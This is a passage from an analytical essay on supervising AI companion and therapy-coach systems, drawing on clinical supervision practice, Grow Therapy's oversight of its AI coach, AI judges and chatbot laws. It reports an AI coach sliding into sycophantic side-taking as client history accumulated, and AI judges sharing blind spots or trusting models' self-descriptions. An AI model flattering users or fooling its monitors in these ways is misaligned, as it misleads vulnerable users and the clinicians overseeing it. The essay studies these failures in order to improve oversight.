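In individual supervision, her supervisor would ask her about the late appointments and what happened to the plan they made last month. In peer consultation, a colleague might ask similar questions but would not normally follow up on them. Peer consultation is enough for a narrow problem, such as whether to refer him to a pain clinic.

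A Balint group would spend its time on the relationship. Michael and Enid Balint started seminars for general practitioners in England in the 1950s. According to *Michael Balint and Balint Groups*, from Texas Children's, doctors in these groups discuss difficult cases without preparing or looking at their notes. The doctor describes the patient from memory, the others ask about the facts, and then they speculate about what is going on between doctor and patient. One might find the patient lonely, and another might admit that he would be furious with him. A third might notice that the doctor talked for ten minutes without mentioning that the patient's wife had died. Working from memory makes sense because what the doctor leaves out may be a clue.

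An AI system could not usefully present its own case this way, because what it leaves out may depend only on which notes the product saved. But several human reviewers could use the method by reading the same history, each writing down what they think the user and the system are avoiding, and only then comparing their answers.

The evidence for Balint groups concerns doctors more than patients. *Balint groups for improving the ability of doctors and medical students*, a meta-analysis, found that empathy scores were 2.4 standard deviations higher than in control groups. That effect is implausibly large for a discussion group, and results varied so much between studies that the average means little. Anxiety fell by a more believable 0.79 standard deviations. The burnout figures come from studies with no control group.

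### When the supervisor is drawn in

A pattern from a therapist's relationship with a client can reappear between the therapist and her supervisor, which psychoanalysts call parallel process. For example, a client might flatter his therapist and keep every answer vague. The therapist then flatters her supervisor and is vague about the client, and the supervisor, who would normally press for details, lets it go.

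*Exploring Parallel Process in Supervisory and Therapeutic Processes* (Fallis, 2025) traces the idea to Harold Searles, who in 1955 described a "reflective process" in which the supervisor's own emotions offer information about the therapy. Rudolf Ekstein and Robert Wallerstein named it "parallel process" in 1958. In 1976 Margery Doehrman repeatedly interviewed two supervisors, four therapists and eight clients, and concluded that patterns also pass from supervision to therapy. The therapy stalled when the therapist and supervisor got stuck, and recovered when they sorted out their difficulty.

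For decades, the evidence was mostly stories like these. *Psychoanalytic Constructs in Psychotherapy Supervision*, a review of the research, counted 17 empirical studies of the alliance between supervisor and supervisee but only one of parallel process. In the best-known later test, Terence Tracey and colleagues (2012) followed 17 sets of supervisor, trainee and client for a semester. They rated how dominant and friendly each person was in recorded sessions, and found similarities passing in both directions. Clients did better when supervisor and trainee grew more alike. Fallis points out that the team rated only the middle 20 minutes of each therapy session, and that many recordings were missing. Zetzer (2015) recalls in *Parallel Process in Multicultural Supervision* that the journal printed the study back to back with an article by the sceptic C. Edward Watkins.

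Fallis then ran a test with 18 trainees and 21 of their clients, who filled in questionnaires three times over a 13-week semester. If parallel process were common, a trainee's relationship with the supervisor should resemble the one with the client. It sometimes did, but even the matches are ambiguous, because the trainees rated both relationships, and a cheerful trainee may rate everything highly. A more interesting result was that clients who had a poor alliance with their therapist did badly mainly when the therapist also had a poor alliance with the supervisor. With only 21 pairs, this could easily be chance. If it is real, it suggests that good supervision stops a problem from spreading, which is nearly the opposite of parallel process.

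Critics have also warned that the label can do harm. A trainee may be evasive because the supervisor is grading her, or because she doesn't know what to do. A supervisor who blames the client's influence will miss these causes, and may also overlook her own part in the difficulty.

Parallel process is a reasonable hunch about a particular case, but the research does not support much more than that. Outside consultation can help whether or not the hunch is right, because a newcomer has no earlier judgement to defend. A supervisor who has followed a therapist for two years probably likes her, has approved most of her decisions, and would be embarrassed to find that one of them was wrong. Someone who reads a user's messages every month could similarly come to share the user's view of her sister.

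Some clinics do this routinely. *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (2026) describes one that films all its supervision sessions. The supervisors meet the training director every week to review the footage.

### An AI coach at Grow Therapy

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of clinicians reviewing an AI system in use. The system is an AI coach from Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians. The coach talks to therapy clients between sessions, and had 352,649 conversations with them over about ten months.

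Scult and colleagues prefer human-on-the-loop oversight, in which people review selected cases and overall performance. They reject human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a clinician checks every reply, citing vigilance research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. As the AI improves, its errors become rarer, which makes the reviewer's job harder.

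The argument from attention is better than the argument from scale, at least for this product. The coach had about 1,160 conversations a day. If a clinician needs ten minutes to read one, about 24 people working eight-hour days could read them all afterwards, though this would be expensive. Checking each reply before the client sees it would be much worse, because someone who writes at midnight would have to wait until a clinician was available. Neither would be feasible for a companion system with millions of users.

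The first of Grow's three layers of oversight comes before release. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which are to help clients practise skills and not to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. The team then tests each new version on simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking more of his medication than prescribed. In another, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and the mock coach agrees with everything and suggests dropping the friend. An AI judge marked the mock coach down for "sycophantic collusion".

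In the second layer, a separate model checks each message during the conversation for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the chat, shows crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations with the coach and switch the coach off.

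In the third layer, another model scores every finished conversation, and psychologists and social workers read some of them. They give priority to conversations with safety events and read a larger share of those that scored badly or ran unusually long. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations to find problems the model failed to flag.

The reviewers found two faults that matter here. The safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need, so the team adjusted its thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in disputes with other people. Scult and colleagues traced this partly to the coach's memory. As the client's version of events accumulated over many turns, the coach increasingly mirrored the client's emotions and stopped challenging them. After the team gave the coach less of the earlier conversation, its score for avoiding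 sycophancy improved.

This is some of the best evidence so far that accumulated history can make a system take sides, because it comes from real clients and changing the memory changed the behaviour. But Scult and colleagues do not report how large the improvement was, or whether the shorter memory made the coach worse at anything else. A coach that no longer has its March conversations, for example, cannot ask in June how a client's letter to a daughter turned out. The fix also suggests that the coach may do better with less history, while whoever reviews the relationship needs nearly all of it.

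### What the fourfold figure leaves out

Reviewers judged flagged conversations to be poor about four times as often as unflagged ones, so the scores help clinicians decide what to read. Scult and colleagues do not report how many poor conversations the scores miss.

The share of poor conversations that the system catches depends on how many it flags. Suppose it flags 100 in every 1,000, and reviewers would judge 20% of those and 5% of the rest to be poor. The flags would then catch 20 poor conversations and miss 45. If flagged conversations were still four times as likely to be poor, the system would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to catch half of the poor ones. The team presumably has these numbers, since it reviews a random sample. Publishing them would make the account much more useful.

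Reviewers were less likely to find a low-scoring conversation problematic when the safety model had intervened in it. This may mean the intervention worked, as Scult and colleagues believe. The scoring model may also give low scores to conversations that are merely distressing to read.

Automated scoring found the client's language more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and the client seemed more motivated in 64.9%. There was no comparison group, and people often feel better after writing about a problem. If a woman complained to an AI companion about her sister for ninety evenings, her language might have scored as more positive or hopeful by the end of most of those conversations.

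No trial has yet compared clients who have the coach with clients who don't, or the coach with and without clinicians' review. The company's white paper, by Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in mental health*, calls its results "early signals, not clinical proof". Five people wrote the oversight paper, and all disclose ties to Grow. Three are employees, one is an adviser, and the fifth collaborates with the company on research. These ties don't make the account false, and companies rarely describe their own product's faults this openly, but the same company built the coach, chose the standards, employed the reviewers and reported the result.

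### Reviewing a relationship

Grow's clinicians select conversations, and a sample of conversations can miss how a relationship changes over time. If reviewers read one conversation in 50, someone who talks to a companion every evening for three months will have about two of her 90 conversations read, perhaps one from April and one from June, and perhaps by different people. Neither reviewer would know that she had stopped mentioning her sister's children.

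Grow's review found a gradual fault, which is a reason not to dismiss this kind of sampling. But the fault affected many clients and was visible from beginning to end in long conversations. A change that happens to one user over 90 short conversations is much harder to find. Grow's data may also contain few long relationships. Ramotar and colleagues report that nearly 80,000 clients used the coach in its first five months, so clients probably averaged fewer than five conversations each over the ten months.

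A team with time to read 1,500 conversations could read one from each of 1,500 users or 15 from each of 100. Reading one per user is better for finding faults in the product, and reading 15 per user is better for finding slow changes in a relationship, so an operator needs some of each. If a slow problem affects 2% of users, a random sample of 100 users would include only about two of them. The team should therefore choose most of the 15-conversation histories from users whose monitoring has shown a change, and a few at random to find problems the monitoring misses.

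Reading 15 conversations is useful only if they are the right ones and the reviewer can see what happened between them. A case file for one user could contain the following.

| In the file | What a reviewer can check with it |
| --- | --- |
| The user's aims in their own words, with dates and later changes | Which aims the conversations have dropped |
| The system's intended role, and the date of every update | Whether a change began with the product |
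| Monthly measures of the user and the system on one timeline | When things changed, and which side changed first |
| Every saved note about the user, with the message behind it | Whether the system has kept only one side of a story |
| Full conversations from the start, from before and after each change, and from the past week, plus three chosen at random | How the tone and subjects have moved |
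| The user's own comments | What was role-play, and what has happened offline |
| Earlier reviews, including what each reviewer expected to happen next | Whether the reviewer's judgement holds up |

The review includes three random conversations because software picks most of the others and may overlook the same thing every time. The reviewer records predictions because without them she could easily decide later that things were going roughly as expected. If she wrote in March that the user would soon be seeing friends again, and finds in June that he isn't, she has to explain the difference. Someone new could take every third review, and should read the conversations before the earlier reviewers' opinions.

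### AI that supervises therapists

Reading a file like this might take an hour or two, so operators will want AI to do it. Researchers have begun building AI supervisors for human therapists, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, tested three open-weight models on real therapy for people with serious mental illness. The models read transcripts of hour-long sessions and judged 60 yes-or-no items, such as whether the therapist had set an agenda. Two expert supervisors had rated 30 of the sessions, including ten that both rated. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The two supervisors reached 0.71. The best AI result was 0.50, but the researchers preferred a set-up that reached 0.46 because its errors were less lopsided.

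Even these figures may slightly overstate the model's performance, since the researchers tried 45 combinations of model and method on the same 30 sessions and chose the best. The preferred model did best when it had to find the relevant passages before giving a score, which is good practice for human raters too. In a separate trial, its scores distinguished cognitive behavioural therapy from supportive conversation on four of five skills. Across the eight weeks of the original treatment, its scores for social-skills training rose in weeks seven and eight, when the manual calls for it. A series of scores can therefore track a change in what a therapist does. But the scores could miss a therapist who sets an agenda and reviews the homework every week while carefully avoiding her client's drinking.

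The preferred model also wrote feedback for the therapists, which experts rated between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5. But when three experts compared pairs of feedback, their agreement was only slightly better than chance on which was more actionable (a kappa of 0.15) and no better than chance on which was clearer (−0.02).

Other systems have had easier tests. *First, Do No Harm* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI supervisor trained to catch counsellors' mistakes that sound kind. For example, a client hints that people would be better off without him, and the counsellor says she is sure his family loves him, which closes the subject before she has asked about suicide. The team created 9,915 examples by telling an AI playing a novice counsellor to make a particular mistake with a simulated client. Part of the supervisor's training rewarded explanations that helped a weaker model find the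 mistake without giving away the answer.

The best version identified the type of mistake with an F1 score of 94%, and another found the offending sentences with a score of 74%. The mistakes were produced on request, unlike those of real counsellors, so these scores are weak evidence of how the system would do in a clinic. The human test involved six students, who felt more confident after reading the feedback, but it didn't measure whether they had become better counsellors.

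Sharma and colleagues tested their system on 22 interviews conducted by a virtual agent. It recognised two basic interviewing techniques almost every time, but assessed risk correctly in only 63.6% of the interviews, with a confidence interval that includes 50%. In *MyMentorLLM* (2026), an AI mentor scored simulated sessions on an 11-item scale of therapeutic skill and linked its comments to passages in the transcript.

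These systems can help a supervisor decide which parts of a session to review. None of the tests required an AI supervisor to judge a relationship over months.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

In the study by Pillai and colleagues, two AI judges also compared the pairs of feedback, and they agreed with each other far more than the clinicians did, at 0.48 and 0.45. The judges may have been more careful, or they may simply have had similar tastes.

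Research on other tasks gives reason to take the second explanation seriously. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that this is a particular risk when the judge and the model it evaluates come from the same family, since they tend to have similar training data and gaps in knowledge.

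Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far the errors of ten judges went together and found an average correlation of 0.21. That sounds low, but a standard formula shows what it does to a panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

independent judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

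The ten judges were worth about three and a half independent ones. Errors overlapped more among the most accurate frontier models, even when different companies had made them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine frontier models from seven families were worth only about two independent judges on tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. The best single model did at least as well as the whole panel. A different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for making decisions, and their errors overlapped too.

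None of this research is about companion systems. A judge can also still catch faults that it shares to some degree, and Grow's judge did mark down the mock coach that took sides. But a second model's approval should not count as a second opinion until the operator has compared both models' errors with human ratings. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples for this comparison. For long relationships, those examples would be case files that several clinicians had read independently.

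A shared blind spot resembles parallel process in that the reviewer misses what the helper missed, but the two arise differently. In parallel process, the supervisor picks up the pattern from the supervisee, so it can grow over months, and the supervisor may recover once someone points it out. Two models can have the same fault before they interact because their training was similar, so replacing the reviewing model with a fresh copy would not help.

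*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) provides the nearest AI counterpart to a supervisor who believes the supervisee's account. In that study, models answered questions about their own character, and AI judges and people rated samples of the models' behaviour. The AI judges' ratings tended to match the models' self-descriptions in a way the human ratings did not. An operator that checked a companion's self-description against an AI judge might therefore be reassured by agreement that human readers wouldn't support.

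Grow's coach took on the client's view as the history built up, and an AI judge that reads the same history might too. One could test this by having a judge score June's conversations twice, once on their own and once after reading everything since January, and comparing both sets of scores with human reviewers' scores. If the long history made the judge more lenient than human reviewers who had also read it, that would look a lot like parallel process.

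### Reviewers inside and outside the company

Human reviewers' blind spots depend partly on who employs them. Grow's in-house clinicians know the product and can talk to its engineers, so they could trace the coach's side-taking to its memory and get it changed. An outsider who read the same conversations might have noticed the problem but would have struggled to find the cause. In-house review also exposes private chats to fewer people.

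But employees may hesitate to report that a popular feature is bad for people, and after a year they may no longer notice things a newcomer would. At the clinic that films its supervisors, the training director can keep them consistent, but she is also an employee and may have the same problems.

Grow has an outside security firm test the coach and an advisory panel comment on its development. Ramotar and colleagues describe the panel's members as "independent experts serving as accountability partners". One of them, Ethan Goh, is also the adviser among the five people who wrote the oversight paper. Advice on a product's design is valuable, but neither account describes anyone outside the company rereading conversations that its own staff have passed.

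The client's own therapist can read the coach's conversations and ask the client about them the following week, and she may know whether he has really made up with his brother. But she finds her clients through Grow, so she isn't fully independent of it. Neither account reports how often therapists read the conversations. Someone who uses a companion system without being in therapy has no one in a comparable role.

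Reviewers' training matters as well. In *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, clinical supervisors from several schools of therapy assessed a session in which ChatGPT acted as the therapist. Some praised how well it followed the client and spotted patterns between her and her partner. All thought it moved too fast and left her too little room to explore. Feminist family therapists saw this as a masculine way of dominating the conversation, while others saw too much attention to technique. Because the supervisors started from such different theories, their agreement about the pace is more convincing than agreement among reviewers with the same training would be.

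In-house clinicians should probably do most of the reading, with outsiders checking part of it. The outsiders should draw their own random sample, including files that the company's reviewers considered fine, and rate each file before seeing the company's verdict. They should be free to publish how often they disagreed with the company's reviewers. The company would still be paying them, directly or through a regulator, so it shouldn't be able to drop them for finding too many problems.

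## Acting on what is found

An outside reader can publish her disagreement with a company but can't make it change anything, whereas a clinical supervisor can often make a practitioner change. How much power the supervisor has depends on whom she supervises and where.

### What a supervisor can do

Suppose the counsellor whose sessions with a divorced man had become too pleasant tells her supervisor that they now have coffee after each one. The supervisor would start by asking how this began and whether she does it with any other clients. Those questions may be enough. If they aren't, the supervisor can advise her to end the coffees and talk with him about why.

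If the counsellor is a trainee, the supervisor can instruct her to stop instead of leaving the decision to her, and under the American guidelines the supervisor is legally responsible for her work. A qualified British counsellor is normally responsible for her own work, and her supervisor's powers depend on what they have agreed and on whether an employer backs the supervisor.

If the supervisor is still worried, she can ask for recordings of every session with this client. She can also restrict the counsellor's practice, for example by limiting sessions with the client to the clinic. If the counsellor can no longer work with him properly, she and the supervisor can transfer him to another counsellor. He would lose someone he trusts, so they would usually plan a last session and an introduction to the new counsellor. Finally, the supervisor can report the counsellor to a licensing board or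 professional body, which decides whether she may keep practising under its licence or registration.

The order assumes there is time. A supervisor who learns that the two are sleeping together would not begin with advice.

A consultant can ask the same questions and give the same advice as a supervisor, but he can't demand a recording or move the client to another therapist. He can still report something serious, and the law or his profession's rules may require him to. The outside experts who advise AI companies are mostly consultants in this sense.

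### The same steps for an AI system

The table applies similar steps to the woman who complained to her companion system about her sister every evening and stopped phoning her.

| Step | What it could mean for her | Who should approve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell her what the reviewer noticed | She sees that she last mentioned phoning her sister in March | The reviewer |
| Change the replies | The companion asks how her sister might describe the quarrel | The reviewer, within the role she signed up for |
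| Correct or shorten the memory | The note "her sister is controlling" becomes "she felt controlled during the quarrel" | The woman, after reading the note |
| Suggest other support | The companion names a counselling service she can afford and later asks how it went | The reviewer |
| Involve a person | A clinician offers a call, or the operator contacts a cousin she chose | The woman in advance, or a clinician if she is in danger |
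| Pause the service | The companion stops for a week, with a known end date | The woman, or a clinician in an emergency |
| Correct the model | The companion handles family quarrels differently for everyone | A senior clinician and the engineers, after a trial |

Telling her comes first because she may know something that settles the matter. For example, she may have been phoning her sister for weeks without mentioning it.

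The step an operator takes should also fit the strength of the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues argue that recurring and compounding patterns, rather than isolated signals, should trigger interventions, and that the response should be proportionate. In the earlier calculation, a single flag for dependence was right about 17% of the time. An operator that acted on single flags would disturb about five people who weren't dependent for every one who was. That is tolerable if the operator asks each person a short question, but not if it suspends their access for a week.

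Correcting an AI's memory has no real equivalent in therapy, since a supervisor can't edit what a counsellor remembers. Grow Therapy's team shortened its coach's memory for every client, but an operator can also change it for just one. Rewording a one-sided note is usually better than a full reset, which would also delete everything a client would hate to explain again, such as her late mother's name.

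People and models also differ in how far a correction spreads. A counsellor who works out why she accepted the coffees will probably be more careful with her next client. If the operator adds an instruction to one user's context window, it affects only that user's companion, while a change to the model affects every user, including those who had no problem.

If an AI companion with a million users sides too readily with 2% of them, making it challenge everyone more could help up to 20,000 people. If the change upsets 3% of the other 980,000, it upsets 29,400. It might still be worth making, because losing touch with a sister is worse than being annoyed by a chatbot. But the developer can't know how many people the change will upset without first trying it on a small group. If a fault endangers people, the developer should fix it at once, without waiting for a trial.

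### What an intervention can cost

Some users of the companion app Soulmate experienced its shutdown as the loss of a relationship. They reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. These accounts don't show how common such reactions are, but they are a good reason not to treat shutting down an app as the safe option. A therapist who retires gives notice and helps clients find someone else. An operator could at least announce a date, let users save their chats, and leave them time to say goodbye.

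A company can cause a similar loss without closing anything. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, and many users complained that their companions had turned cold. An operator that makes a companion less affectionate to reduce dependency could have the same effect on the most attached users, the people it is trying to help. It should tell them beforehand what will change and why, and make the change gradually where that is safe.

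Suggesting other support may be less harmless than it looks, because someone who gets a helpline number every time she mentions feeling sad may stop mentioning it. A companion should still refer anyone in danger. In less urgent cases, it would probably do better to ask a question first and to make fewer, more specific referrals. The chatbot in Nguyen's transcripts that encouraged a woman to see a therapist could have found out by asking that she couldn't afford one.

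Pausing the service is riskiest when the user is most distressed. Grow's coach can pause and notify the client's therapist, but most people who use an AI companion have no therapist connected to it. If the chat stops at midnight, a frightened user has only a phone number to call and nobody to talk to who knows her. Before pausing a chat for safety, an operator should offer to connect the user to a person and keep the chat open while she waits.

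### Who should control the limits

An adult may reasonably say that her relationship with an AI is nobody else's business. People watch television every night or stay friends with someone who always agrees with them, and no one reviews those habits. A company that decides a relationship has become unhealthy is applying its own idea of a good life to someone after reading about only one part of her life.

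This is a strong objection to restricting users, but it applies only weakly to giving them information. Showing a woman that she hasn't mentioned phoning her sister since March doesn't restrict her. Reminding her of a goal she wrote down in January doesn't impose anyone else's values on her, provided she can change the goal.

The company is also already influencing her. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a January report for two American consumer groups, describes how Character.AI sent users follow-up emails that prompted them to continue their conversations. Ending those emails would restrict the company and leave users free to chat as much as they liked.

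It is harder to decide how to act when adults have lost control of their use. Overreliance can itself reduce autonomy, but a reviewer could use the claim that he was restoring autonomy to justify overriding anyone whose choices he disliked. It would be safer for the operator to ask people, when they start using the companion for support, whom to contact and whether to impose a break if they lose control. They could change their answers later, perhaps with a day's delay before the change takes effect, so that nobody cancels the arrangement during a bad night.

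Children have less claim than adults to decide for themselves, and their parents normally set limits in many other parts of their lives. But a parent can be the problem. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about her violent father, an automatic message to him could put her in danger.

Most of us accept that someone may step in without consent when a person is in immediate danger. The danger justifies this, so the operator should give control back to them once the danger has passed. A man who was suicidal in April but is out of danger by June has the same right as any other adult to refuse a review.

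People with cognitive impairment don't fit neatly into any of these groups, because their ability to decide varies and often declines. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 such people aged 60 or over who used conversational AI, mainly to manage their health and ask medical questions. Twelve used it for emotional companionship. Protective measures, such as caregiver oversight and limits on what the AI could do, supported people with severe impairment but could restrict the autonomy of those with mild impairment.

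Their method makes the first half of this finding less certain. The researchers interviewed 31 people directly and learned about the other 14 from seven relatives and seven doctors. Those 14 included all 11 people with severe impairment, so the evidence that limits suit this group comes from relatives and doctors who may help set them. Meng and colleagues recognize this problem and argue that the tension between safety and autonomy persists as impairment worsens but becomes less visible, because people become less able to notice a limit or object to it.

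Meng and colleagues also cite the "dignity of risk", which holds that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks. On this view, a diagnosis alone shouldn't transfer control to a daughter or a doctor. They favour designs that change with the person's condition. For example, a man with mild impairment could decide how long he talks to a companion, while his daughter approves any payment over $50. Someone would have to review the arrangement regularly and ask him about it for as long as he can answer.

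### What the law requires

Several American states now regulate chatbots. California and New York have each passed two laws on companion systems, and the newer law in each state is not yet in force. The California Legislature's first, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026 and is mainly about disclosure and crises. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referral to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

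New York's companion law also covers users of every age. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), operators must also tell users at the start of an interaction that they aren't communicating with a human. They don't have to give this opening notice more than once a day, but they must repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

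California's governor signed a second law, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026. It is much closer to a supervisor's concerns, but only for users under 18. The law sets defaults that only a parent can change (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The companion doesn't carry earlier conversations into new ones, sends no push notifications, and limits use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The memory default has a partial exception for users aged 16 and 17. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from encouraging emotional reliance, flattering the child excessively, discouraging breaks, or claiming a special understanding of the child.

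If an operator concludes that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm, it must tell a parent whose account is connected to the child's, make it easy for the child to contact a crisis line, or both. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators would have to alert parents, but the text of the law allows the crisis line instead. An operator need not tell a parent if that would risk serious harm to the child, which may help the girl with the violent father.

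Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027. The law seems to drop the old requirement to remind minors to take breaks on 1 January 2027, which would leave a six-month gap.

New York's second law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors and for anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked. These features include flattery, claims of a personal relationship, and encouragement to keep the conversations secret or withdraw from others. The companion also can't use personal or health information that the user gave it in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago.

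| Law | Users covered | Crisis and disclosure | Dependency over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, 2025 | Everyone | Crisis protocol, and disclosure where someone could be misled | Break reminders for known minors only |
| New York, 2025 | Everyone | Crisis referral, and a notice at least every three hours | Nothing specific |
| California, 2026 | Under-18s | Crisis referral, with parental notice or a direct crisis line | Time limits, memory off by default, no encouraging emotional reliance |
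| New York, 2026 | Under-18s and anyone whose age is unchecked | No promotion of self-harm or posing as human | No flattery, simulated relationship or personal information from earlier sessions |

None of these laws limits dependency in adults whose age the operator has checked. California's new law also requires operators to either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone, so adults who would rather not prove their age may get a child's version. In *Adam's Law*, two lawyers, Eichen and Leong (2026), expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose assistants, because it depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it.

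The laws on minors regulate product design but don't require anyone to monitor a user's relationship with a chatbot over time. An operator could obey every rule and never learn that a 16-year-old had stopped seeing her friends. California's two-hour limit also applies separately to each operator's chatbots, so after reaching it she could switch to another company's.

New York's rules may even prevent some good care. They ban unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A companion that heard about a bad day at school might break the law by asking whether things had been like this for long. Chu and colleagues found that Replika consistently asked vulnerable users follow-up questions, and a supervisor would usually want more of these. The memory rule would also stop the companion from asking a week later whether the user had talked to her teacher. The legislature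 may have decided, defensibly, that companionship for children is too risky to be worth improving, but these rules prevent the relationship rather than oversee it.

China's internet regulator dealt with dependency more directly in the draft rules on human-like interactive AI that it published in December 2025. Under the draft, providers had to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when a user showed signs of addiction, and send a reminder to anyone who had used the service for two hours without stopping. If a user spoke of suicide, a person had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A draft is not binding, and final rules can differ. This one covered adults, which the limits on dependency in California and New York mostly don't, but it also required companies to constantly assess everyone's feelings.

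Williams and colleagues report that Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, considers that general-purpose AI may be a medical device when people use it for a medical purpose. Developers must then either prevent people from seeking health support through the product or show that it is safe for that use. Proof of safety could include evidence about dependency over months, but the position, as Williams and colleagues describe it, does not specifically require this. It presumably also would not cover someone who uses an AI companion only for company.

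### Who can overrule the company

Most of the steps in the first table cost the operator money if they work. For example, a user who phones her sister in the evenings chats less. Hengesbach and Winters point out that Character.AI sold better memory as part of its paid version. A reviewer there who recommended a shorter memory for a heavily involved subscriber would have been asking the company to withdraw a feature the subscriber had paid for.

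Legal liability pushes companies the other way, but mostly over crises. A company that fears a lawsuit over a suicide has good reason to give out helpline numbers too often, but little reason to ask why someone has talked to its product for five hours every day since spring. From July 2027, California's first law will also require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued. That count doesn't show whether anybody got help, and it can rise because a company is careful or because its software is crude.

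An earlier version of California's 2025 law would have banned giving unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final law contains neither ban. Amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters, according to a later legislative analysis.

Adam's Law brings back outside audits for products that admit children. CalMatters (2026) shows that an earlier version also gave operators a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk to minors and required the attorney general to publish a yearly report on the audits. Both provisions were dropped. The first audits are due by 2029, with further audits every two years, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's new owner will probably qualify for this exemption if its size is close to what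 its $32 million bid suggests.

The auditors will check whether an operator has followed policies that comply with the law, so they are closer to accountants than to supervisors. The law has two versions of the audit section, and another bill determines which one applies. One version lets the operator pay the auditor but forbids payment that depends on the result. That rule would also be sensible for reviewers of human-AI relationships.

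State prosecutors have power over companies, but they usually act late. Under New York's new law, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that penalties could include shutting a chatbot down. Levy also reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under ordinary consumer protection law, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. Consumer law may therefore offer adults some protection that the companion laws don't. But a lawsuit can't promptly decide whether one woman's companion should stop taking her side.

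Somebody inside the company has to make that decision, and it shouldn't be anyone whose pay depends on how much people use the product. A senior clinician could have written authority to change an individual user's companion if the user agrees, to intervene in an emergency, and to delay an update that the reviewers think will encourage dependency. Managers could overrule the clinician only in writing. An outside reviewer would read each of those decisions along with the case behind it, and publish how often managers overruled the clinician and how many times the reviewer thought they were wrong. The company could still ignore the criticism, as a counsellor can ignore a consultant, unless the law gave a regulator the power to act on it.
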